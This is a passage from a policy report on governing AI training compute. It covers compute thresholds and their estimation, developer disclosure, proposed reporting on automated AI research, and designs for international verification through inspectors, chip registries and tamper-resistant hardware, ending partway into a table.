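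The Commission's guidelines also let developers estimate training compute either from their hardware or from the size of the model and its data, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. That margin is acceptable for models well above the threshold, but a developer whose model is just below it has some freedom to choose the method that keeps the estimate there.

### What developers publish now

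OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the model's training compute as 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the training compute along with the model's size, hardware and training method, citing competition and safety. Most leading American companies have since withheld training compute too. The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their main models in 2025 included dozens of pages on tests for hacking and biological weapons but no FLOP total. The figures that did come out were shared informally, as in February 2025, when Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model.

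Developers that release their weights tend to publish more about training compute. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model, along with the chip-hours, and DeepSeek published the chip-hours for V3. These disclosures reveal less that is secret, since anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters.

The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, so the other companies are choosing to disclose less.

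The G7 governments back the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary scheme in which organizations report how they reduce the risks of advanced AI. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) found that its flexibility drew in a wide range of participants but also had drawbacks. Because each company chooses what to describe, the scheme is unlikely to produce comparable FLOP totals.

### Estimating a run from outside

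Epoch AI publishes estimates for models whose developers say nothing. It has two main methods, which match the two that the Commission accepts.

The first counts operations from the model's size and data. Each token, a word or part of one, takes about two operations per weight in the forward pass, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more in the backward pass, so:

**training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens**

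GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly OpenAI's figure. Llama 3.1's largest model had 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta published. The method can't be used for most closed models because their developers publish neither number. It also leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning. For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the calculation requires the number of active weights.

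The second method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for the same Llama model. At 40% utilisation, that gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16% too high because the real utilisation was nearer 35%. An analyst who knows the chip-hours can come quite close. Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 depends on the accuracy of leaked reports that about 25,000 older Nvidia A100 chips ran for some three months.

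When neither method works, analysts compare a model's test scores with those of models whose compute they know. This is the weakest approach, because better algorithms and more reinforcement learning also raise scores. Epoch expects its most confident estimates to be within about a factor of three of the truth, and its speculative ones within about a factor of thirty.

An error of a factor of three in an outside estimate is tolerable for some legal purposes. With an estimate of 8 × 10^25, the true figure would lie between about 2.7 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^26. The model would clearly be above the EU threshold, but the estimate would not prove that it is above California's. Regulators can use outside estimates to decide which developers to ask, but the estimates would be poor evidence for a fine.

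### Promises made in 2026

The White House Accord of September 2026 is not legally binding, so a signatory that ignored its commitments on internal controls and outside audits would face embarrassment but no penalty. If a company agreed, an auditor already examining its controls could also check its compute records at little extra cost.

OpenAI's commitments of November 2026 concern the neighbours of its data centers and do not include disclosing training compute. According to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, the company promised to pay for electricity and grid upgrades, stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials, and publish construction plans before building starts. The plans should still help outside observers estimate how large a site will be. OpenAI also wants lawmakers to limit other developers' use of non-disclosure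 agreements, which would make information about more sites available.

### Disclosing the compute that goes into AI research

If advanced AI is only a few years away, the amount of AI research that AI systems do on their own may matter more than the size of any one training run. If AI is speeding up its own development, a government would want to know before the results appear in a finished model. Governments can learn almost nothing about this from the training compute totals used in current laws.

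*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that AI developers file quarterly reports on automated research. The requirement would apply only to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The reports are modeled on those that public companies file with US securities regulators, so developers would also have to report major changes between quarters within four business days.

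Each filing would give the share of compute used for autonomous work in each of four broad research categories. A developer might report that AI agents ran 30% of its experiments, measured by compute, without human direction, up from 10% the previous quarter. It would also report the share of the agents' work that a person examined. Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers these measures to companies' own estimates of how many researcher-hours the AI saved, because an examiner can check them against records. This preference is sensible because the software that assigns jobs to chips already logs which job used which machine and for how long.

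The difficult part is defining autonomous work. If an engineer asks an agent to improve a training method and the agent launches fifty experiments, one company might count all fifty as autonomous and another might count none. The proposal leaves such measurement rules to a regulator, which would need to settle this case early to make figures from different companies comparable.

Other groups want some of this information made public. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that companies share information on trends in automated research and that Congress require transparency about how they manage the risks. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's reworked bill would add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Companies have already published a few measurements, such as OpenAI's task completion rates, but each company chooses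 what to measure and when to stop publishing.

### Who checks the figure, and what a false one costs

The European Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and fine a developer for supplying incorrect information. Fines can reach 3% of yearly revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. It is unclear how often the Commission's staff will check whether a declared FLOP total is accurate.

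In the American states, nobody has the job of checking developers' compute disclosures. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and a developer's compliance with its own safety framework, but it doesn't mention statements about compute. A developer that falsely claimed to be under the threshold would be liable mainly for the reports it then failed to publish, at up to $1 million per violation. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or roughly $140 million at two dollars an hour, so the maximum fine for one violation is under 1% of the cost of the run. In Illinois, the penalty for false information in a disclosure statement is $1,000 for each day the developer leaves it uncorrected, or $365,000 for a full year.

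The Illinois auditors will have the best access. From 2028 they can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted documents, and developers can't make their pay depend on the results. But they will audit compliance with the safety duties, so they would look at compute only if they doubted the developer's judgment of which models the law covers.

Employees may be a better check than any of these. SB 53's special protections for staff who report violations cover only people responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who run the clusters and know the FLOP count best may not qualify, but California's general whistleblower law still protects them.

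A regulator could also compare the declared figure with a cloud provider's records, but those give only an upper limit on the compute used, so they can't prove that a developer declared too little to avoid a threshold. To prove that, an examiner would need the chip readings and training logs, or the number of weights and tokens to put into the formula. A simpler rule would presume that a developer passed the threshold if its rented or owned chips could have done so, unless the developer, which has the logs, shows otherwise.

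### Whether training compute still tracks capability

Capability still rises with training compute, but compute predicts capability less well than it did when governments chose their thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, or multiplying it by 16 over three years. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when the US government first adopted that figure as a threshold, would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, which is below the EU threshold.

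Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to which model is stronger. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, although GPT-5 was the stronger model. OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning on a smaller base model. If GPT-5 took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is quite possible, a rule that applied that threshold to each model separately would have required a report on GPT-4.5 but not on GPT-5.

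The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is growing quickly. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in 2026. A fixed threshold will therefore cover many models that are no longer among the most capable. It will also miss some of the most capable models because they are smaller.

Lawmakers can respond by changing the threshold. The Commission can do this without a new act, and California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year from January 2027, considering, among other things, whether someone other than the developer could verify who is covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) suggests covering developers instead of individual models, because the abilities of current systems also come from the software around a model.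 Covering developers is the better fix for rules meant to last three years. Few companies can build the most capable systems, that group changes slowly, and a covered company gains nothing by keeping its next model just below a threshold.

The figure can still be useful. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* argues for using compute as a first filter that leads to closer scrutiny. Compute has one advantage over capability tests, since developers can estimate it before training starts.

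### Trade secrets and confidential reporting

Developers object that disclosing a FLOP total would help their competitors. A rival could use the total to estimate the model's size. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that a given amount of training compute produces the best model when there are about 20 tokens for each weight. Putting that ratio into the formula for training compute gives 120 times the square of the number of weights, so a rival who learned that a model took 10^26 FLOP could estimate that it had about 900 billion weights. The same calculation gives 560 billion for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion. The estimate would be worse for a model trained with heavy reinforcement learning. The rival would also learn the approximate cost of the run and something of the company's strategy, but nothing about the data or the training methods, which are harder to copy.

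The case for secrecy is stronger for automated research, because the share of compute that a company gives to its agents comes close to describing how the company works. Americans for Responsible Innovation would keep filings about it confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests, and would have the government publish only combined figures. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for errors they found and corrected in good faith, and never for a truthful disclosure alone. The last protection is important because a company that expects to be penalized for an alarming figure has a reason to count in a way that makes the figure smaller.

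Confidential filing also prevents outside researchers such as Epoch from checking the figures, and a regulator with few technical staff could miss errors that those researchers would quickly find. A law could require developers to publish a range for training compute, such as 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and give the exact figure and the training logs to the regulator. Competitors would learn little more from a range that wide than they already do from Epoch's better estimates.

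## Slower regimes: inspections, chip registries and purpose-built hardware

The quick measures rely mostly on what companies report and what outsiders can see. A more ambitious regime would put inspectors, sensors or tamper-resistant hardware inside data centers, so that even rival governments could check how each other's chips are used. No such regime exists. Four of the most detailed designs date from 2024 and 2025, and they differ mainly in how much they depend on people, added equipment or new chips.

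### Four designs

Scher and Thiergart looked for ways to find AI chips, to show that known chips aren't being used for a forbidden training run, and to confirm that a safety test used the real model. They assumed the cheater would be a well-funded state. Most of the techniques they collected still needed years of research, but they found that access can often replace technology. For example, inspectors who can enter a data center and count the chips don't need chips that can prove their own location.

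*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and four colleagues, sorts verification methods into six layers. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, either taps that copy the data chips exchange or sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Each layer, once complete, should be able to expose a violation by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues think the three human layers need little preparation, though their value depends on how many insiders know about a violation and how loyal they are. They expect a determined state to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

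In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) asked which agreements states could verify now and which after five years of serious effort. They concluded that states cannot verify rules on data center computing today but could after five years, and that the prospects for verifying rules on AI weapons are poor even then. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers can train across many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spy agencies use the chips too. A scheme that works under those conditions should also work under easier ones.

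The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction, has drafted a full treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop large training runs everywhere, possibly for decades. They admit that the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

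### Where treaty drafts set the limit

Proposals for a worldwide cap on training go back at least to 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft treaty based partly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Taking control* (2023) recommended an initial cap of 10^24 FLOP and regulation of models above a lower threshold. Some later proposals would let one international institution work above the limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists Bilge's plan for a joint laboratory that would build models above 10^23 FLOP, and a plan by Cass-Beggs and others that replaces the numerical limit with a judgement about tolerable risk.

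The MIRI draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. It also bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, because the weights of many strong models are public and nobody can recall them. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must give officials supervised access to its code and data, and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Any group of chips with more computing speed than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored building.

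Scher and colleagues chose 16 by working backwards from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. They need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with an unmonitored cluster could do a small run, but a banned one would be very slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the threshold would affect almost no hobbyists.

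These limits are very low. DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would be illegal, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. They want a margin because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold each year. To make that margin last longer, the draft treaty also restricts research into more efficient training methods, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. Its drafters call research restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", and many readers who accept the rest of the treaty would reject them.

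A government that worries only about the most capable models could instead set the limit at 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP and leave research alone. The limit affects every other part of the regime, since a lower one means more buildings to find, more chips to count and less room for error in checking their use. Baker and his colleagues designed their layers for jobs that use thousands of chips for months, far above the level MIRI wants to police.

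### A register from factory to data center

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the 16-chip limit. The register would list the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and the country would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would still count as working until officials certified its destruction, which would stop owners from writing chips off and repairing them later.

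Owners could keep their chips. Large data centers would stay where they are and be monitored, while owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. This consolidation is necessary because inspectors can't cover tens of thousands of small sites.

Monitoring of new chips would start at the factories that make the processors and their high-bandwidth memory, and continue through packaging, testing and server assembly until the chips reach a declared building. If monitors couldn't track a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. Officials could check owners' declarations against several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers.

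Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the largest data centers in days or weeks. This is plausible because outside researchers have already mapped many of them. The 120-day deadline for everything else looks much too short, given that Malaysia wants chip counts only from its own data centers and still may not have useful figures until 2028. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They offer a staged version in which countries declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and sites above 10,000 in the following 30, but this would give owners of small clusters more time to hide them.

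### Inspectors, cameras and sensors

Inspections could start as soon as governments agree to them. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who count the chips in a data center and then install security cameras to show that none leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear sites around the world in a similar way, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors and more than 23,000 seals. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's tools one by one as a guide for AI.

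Cameras and seals work well for enforcing a rule about where chips are, but less well for a rule about what chips do, because a chip can switch from a permitted job to a banned one in minutes without moving. Uranium, by contrast, has to be enriched, which takes special machines and leaves physical traces.

The MIRI draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Keeping two people on duty around the clock would take about ten staff per site. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which is probably too low by now. Monitoring that many would take 3,400 to 13,000 inspectors. At an assumed $200,000 each, they would cost $0.7 billion to $2.7 billion a year, less than the roughly $3 billion price of 100,000 H100s. Cost is a small obstacle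 compared with persuading the Chinese and US governments to let in each other's inspectors.

Equipment outside the chip would reduce the need for people. Engineers can fit network taps and power sensors to existing machines. Making these devices doesn't require the most advanced factories, so both sides could examine them or even make them together. Harack and colleagues think that designing, building and deploying them might take as little as several months of focused work. But they also say nobody knows how difficult or expensive it would be to record all data center traffic at scale, and Baker's group expects the strongest taps to need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

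Limiting the connections between chips is simpler. Training on many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data, while answering text questions requires them to exchange very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Engineers could build this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

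How well the slow links work depends on the compute limit being enforced. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, a single group of 128 H100s would take about 31 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 114 days to reach 10^24. The links would therefore block a leading training run but not one slightly above MIRI's ban. They also wouldn't stop a developer from generating answers for reinforcement learning.

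### Re-running declared training

A monitored developer could declare every job its chips do, and a checker could then repeat some of the jobs to see whether the results match. Yonadav Shavit proposed an early version for large training runs in 2023. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights that inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough records of its data and settings to show how training produced those weights. Inspectors would repeat short stretches of the run and compare the result with the next snapshot. Supply-chain monitoring would stop anyone from training on chips outside the system.

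Scher and Thiergart use re-running as one part of what they call compute accounting. The checker adds up everything a cluster could have done, subtracts the work it has confirmed, and asks whether the remainder is enough for a violation:

**unexplained compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × time − confirmed compute**

In 90 days, 10,000 H100s could perform at most about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. To rule out a violation of a 10^26 FLOP limit in that period, the checker needs to account for only about a third of this capacity. With MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, it has to account for more than 99.3%, including any time when the chips were idle.

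The checker doesn't have to repeat all of it. If a fraction f of the declared pieces of work are false and the checker repeats n pieces at random, the chance of catching at least one is:

**chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n**

To hide 10^24 FLOP, the operator of this cluster would have to falsify about 0.65% of its pieces. Re-running 460 pieces would catch the falsification about 95% of the time, if a false piece always fails the check. If each piece is an hour's work on 128 chips, this would take about 59,000 chip-hours, or 0.3% of the cluster's capacity for the 90 days.

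That condition is hard to guarantee. Running the same job twice doesn't always give exactly the same numbers, so the checker has to accept small differences, which a cheat can exploit. A cheat can also construct data and code that pass a partial re-run even though the original job did something else. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

A developer won't send its weights and data to a rival government for checking, so Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both sides build and guard. While a job runs, the developer's hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix the content of the data without revealing it. Later the developer sends the encrypted data to the neutral site, where machines confirm that it matches the commitments, run the agreed tests and release only the results. Chips with confidential computing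 or new devices in the network could produce the commitments.

Nobody has built a neutral data center like this. Harack and colleagues think a system including one is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, again presents such tools as a way to make AI governance credible without exposing state or company secrets.

### Chips in tamper-proof enclosures

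Petrie and colleagues propose building the checker into the hardware. In their design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second, simpler chip called the guarantee processor. All data going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record, encrypt and sign it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by burning out microscopic fuses.

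The guarantee processors in a cluster can combine their records into one signed statement, for example that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, without giving the exact figure. They can also enforce rules, such as stopping a run above a set size unless the developer holds a licence or the model has passed a test. Each guarantee processor would need a firmware update about every three months and would block its AI chip if the owner missed one, so owners could not keep using the chip with old firmware.

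Depending on the version, the owner could set these rules or a group of governments could vote on them. To make this acceptable to both China and the United States, Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source and the factories that make it to be open to monitoring. They hope commercial demand for better protection of model weights will pay for much of the early development, and that export rules will later reward use of the design.

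They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure and that nobody has published a figure for how much it would slow the AI chip by handling all its traffic. A large slowdown would give owners a strong reason to avoid the chips.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of this hardware in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues think retrofitting could take one to two years if officials already know where the chips are. The whole process could therefore take up to four years, and that timeline depends on a chip registry already being in place.

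### The replacement lag

Features built into the AI chip itself spread only as fast as people buy new chips. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power is S today and grows by a factor g each year. After t years it is S × g^t. If every chip made from now on has the feature and nobody retires any old chips, the part without the feature is still S, so:

**share with the feature after t years = 1 − g^(−t)**

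A reasonable range for g is 2 to 3.3. The higher figure applies if the whole stock grows as fast as the record for computing power at a single site, which Epoch AI finds has doubled every seven months.

| Years after the first chips ship | Share with the feature, g = 2 | Share with the feature, g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 75% | 91% |
| 3 | 88% | 97% |
| 4 | 94% | 99% |

The new chips would make up 90% of the stock after 3.3 years at the slower rate and 1.9 years at the faster one. Retiring old chips would shorten these times, but the formula assumes that all makers, including Huawei, adopt the feature on the same day. The four years that a 2024 report by Aarne and others allows for wide use may therefore be more realistic.

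Development comes before replacement and takes longer. Scher and colleagues take from the same report an estimate of two to five years to develop chip features that would hold up against a capable state that fears being caught. Adding 1.9 to 3.3 years for replacement gives 3.9 to 8.3 years. If work began in earnest at the end of 2026, the feature would reach 90% of the stock between late 2030 and the spring of 2035. Waiting until the design was finished to pass a law could add another year, which is how long the Chip Security Act would give Commerce for a much simpler requirement.

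Design is therefore usually the longer delay, and the one governments can shorten by paying for work now. As the chip stock grows, old chips become a smaller share of it, but this does not help enforce a fixed training limit. If today's stock is about 20 million H100-equivalents, a cheater with 0.05% of it would have the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, which could pass 10^26 FLOP in about five months. Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The share matters more for a rule about the largest models of the day, which developers will want to train on the newest chips. To enforce a fixed limit, officials have to find the old chips, retrofit them or wait for them to wear out.

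### What could start before new chips arrive

Most of these regimes don't depend on new AI chips:

| Part | What it needs | Time, by the designers' own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs and staff interviews | Legal protection and agreement | Little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Chip counts and cameras | Access to buildings | Could start at once, according to Scher and Thiergart |
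| Register of clusters | Reporting laws and inspections | 120 days in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Access and minor hardware changes | No major research needed, according to Scher and Thiergart |
| Network taps and power sensors | Added devices and access | Several months at best, according to Harack and colleagues |
| Re-running declared work | Records and a neutral data center | A few years of serious effort, according to Harack and colleagues |
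| Enclosures added to existing chips | Added hardware and a register | Up to four years, combining the estimates of Scher and Thiergart and Scher and colleagues |
| New features inside AI chips | New chips | Two to five years for development, then two to three for replacement |

The first four rows could fit within three years, and so could taps and sensors if the engineering goes well. These estimates count from when governments agree, and reaching agreement can take longer than any of the engineering. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear arms treaty in 1991, and it took effect only in 1994. A frightening event could speed up negotiations. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as a threat that led to fairly quick cooperation between enemies.

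A country can inspect its own data centers without a treaty. The United States could put resident inspectors in its largest ones, as it does in nuclear plants. American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Congress would have to pass a law to allow continuous monitoring, because the Defense Production Act doesn't authorize it. Inspectors would gain experience with methods that a later treaty would need, and engineers could test taps and sensors on machines whose owners must cooperate by law.

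## What the quick measures cover and what they miss

With the five quick measures, a government can learn that a data center exists, who owns it and roughly how many chips it holds, but it mostly has to take the developer's word for what the chips are doing. Inspections, sensors and purpose-built hardware would add most at these known sites. Neither approach is good at finding hidden chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four checks. First, officials confirm that declared models and their outputs came from the declared computing. Second, they confirm that those models have the properties the rules require. Third, they account for the use of every known data center. Fourth, they establish that nobody has a secret data center or a large scattered collection of chips. The quick measures help somewhat with the last two checks and very little with the first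 two.

### Seven cases

The table below assumes that cloud providers check all large customers, including American ones, that operators in the United States and cooperating countries report their chips, that exported chips respond to location checks, and that developers give officials their FLOP totals. No country has all of these measures today, so the table overstates what they currently cover.

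| Case | Existence | Owner | Amount of compute | Actual use | What a full hardware-based regime adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US developer on its own cluster | Operator reports, outside observation | Operator reports, usually outside observation | Operator reports, roughly outside observation | Developer disclosure, unchecked | Sensors and re-run jobs to check the disclosure |
| US developer on rented cloud | Operator reports, outside observation | Operator reports for the chips, cloud checks for the customer | Operator reports, backed by bills | Developer disclosure, partly checked against the provider's records | Sensors and re-run jobs |
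| Chinese firm renting abroad | Cloud checks, above a threshold | Cloud checks | Cloud checks, plus host country reports if they exist | The customer's declaration | Inspectors, if the host country agrees |
| Chinese firm at home | Outside observation of large sites | Usually outside observation | Rough estimate from outside observation | None | Inspectors and sensors, if China agrees |
| Hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents | Outside observation, if nobody disguised the site | None | None | None | A chip register, which limits new supply, and informants |
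| Training split across many sites | Each site separately | Operator reports or cloud checks | Operator reports, if someone adds them up | Developer disclosure | Every declared site monitored, with slow links between them |
| Post-training and internal use | Developer disclosure | Developer disclosure | Operator reports, as an upper limit | Developer disclosure | Re-run samples of declared work |

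The quick measures best cover US developers that rent cloud compute, because the cloud provider also keeps records. The two companies' figures won't always match, even when both are honest. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI models for its own customers may add around 25% to what OpenAI rents. A reporting form would have to specify which company counts those chips.

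When a developer owns its cluster, no outside company keeps records of how it is used, and outside observation can't replace such records. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents, based partly on satellite images and regulatory filings, but it labels Google DeepMind's listing as the user "speculative". The user can also change without any visible sign, as happened when xAI agreed, by May 2026, to rent all of its Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic.

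When a Chinese firm rents chips abroad, detecting it depends on the cloud provider learning who the customer is. A location check would find nothing wrong, since a chip in Johor is where its seller said it would be. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't know how China uses compute without a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme. The Remote Access Rule is a partial KYC scheme that applies above 12,000,000 TPP.

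KYC rules and American reporting duties have no force inside China. Epoch's entry for Huawei's Horinger site names the owner and estimates the size but doesn't name a user. At 40% utilisation, the site's 81,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days, and outsiders would probably first hear of the run when someone released the model. Inspectors could find out much more, but only with Beijing's consent, so better technology alone wouldn't improve coverage there.

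The row for the hidden cluster is the emptiest. Intelligence agencies could help, but only to a limited extent. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the heavy, distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network. A little traffic, such as data downloads, crosses the internet, but it disappears if the owner disconnects the cluster. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling equipment, even underground, but someone has to place them near a site that is already under suspicion.

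Post-training and internal use happen on chips that everyone knows about, but they are hard to tell apart from other work. Internet traffic normally helps to distinguish training from inference, but it can mislead here. A thousand AI agents doing research inside a company send little data to the outside world, so their traffic looks like that of a training run. Only the developer can say which kind of work it is, and current laws don't require it to. A full regime could check by re-running a sample of the declared jobs, including inference.

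Neither approach can catch small further-training runs. Fifteen H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's limit on further training in 100 days. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, instead requires a licence for changes that make a model more capable, however much compute they use. That describes the danger better, but it gives officials no physical quantity to look for.

### How much of the world's compute each measure could reach

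Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. The ownership shares below are out of 20 million, and the usage shares are out of 16 million.

| Measure | Share it could reach | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by large US operators | 78% | 15.7 million of 20.2 million |
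| Cloud checks on all large customers | 51% to 68% | 34.5% + 12.5% + 4%, then up to 17% more |
| Cloud checks under the Remote Access Rule | At most 18% | 100% − 72% − 10% |
| Outside observation | 46%, with a range of 30% to 79% | Epoch AI's mapped sites, December 2026 |
| Location checks on exported chips | About 11% by the end of 2028 | 18% × 60% |
| Disclosure of all compute use by five developers | 38% | 6.1 million of 16 million |
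| Disclosure of final training runs by five developers | Under 10% | 38% × one half × less than one half |

**Operator reports** have the widest reach because so few companies own the chips. The 15.7 million are those that Epoch has traced to named owners outside China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists these owners as the large US hyperscalers and cloud companies plus xAI. Chinese companies own just over 5%, and everyone else owns about 17%.

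**Cloud checks** can only reach chips that somebody rents out. The five hyperscalers own 71% of AI compute, including Google's 25% and Meta's 11.5%. The other 34.5% belongs to Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which are all large cloud providers. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which adds 12.5%. Other large cloud companies own about 4%, which brings the total to about 51%. If every smaller owner were a cloud provider too, the total would be 68%. Both totals are too high, because Amazon and Microsoft use some of their chips themselves.

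The adopted rule covers much less compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The Remote Access Rule doesn't cover the rental of chips in either country. That leaves at most 18%, and Chinese customers presumably rent only a small part of it.

The estimate for **location checks** assumes that the Chip Security Act takes effect at the end of 2027 and that the world's stock of compute then grows by a factor of 2.5 in a year. Chips sold during 2028 would make up 60% of the stock at the end of that year. 60% of the 18% outside the United States and China is about 11% of the world's stock.

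How much **developer disclosure** covers depends on what developers have to disclose. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceX's. The total is about 6.1 million, though the figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, and in 2024 less than half of its research and development compute went into final training runs. If the other four are similar, a law that requires disclosure only about finished models would cover less than a quarter of these companies' computing.

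These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. They also count only the chips a measure could reach, and the quality of the information differs greatly between measures. Operator reports could reach 78% of chips, but they would give the number and location of those chips with little independent evidence of what they are used for.

The two estimates for China show how uncertain the data are. One estimate is that Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI compute, and the other is that 10% of it is in China. Different methods and dates explain some of the difference. Smuggling may explain more, since the ownership figures leave it out. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, or roughly 3% of the world's stock. Adding that to the chips that Chinese companies bought openly gives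 about 9%.

### Which task fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the control of monitored chips or the tracking of new ones, but they assume a complete regime. There, officials can always shut down a monitored building as a last resort, because all its chips depend on one power supply. None of the quick measures lets anyone do this, so with those measures alone, control fails even at the largest and best-known sites.

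Tracking new chips is feasible in principle, since Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for advanced chips is out of reach for some years. But no quick measure follows every chip from the factory to a declared building, so chips can be smuggled. The median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would fill 66 hidden clusters of 10,000.

How hard it is to find hidden chips depends on the compute threshold and on how patient the violator is. At 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, one H100 performs about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. That gives the size of cluster needed to break each of the limits in the treaty proposals:

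| Limit on a training run | H100-equivalents needed for 100 days | H100-equivalents needed for a year |
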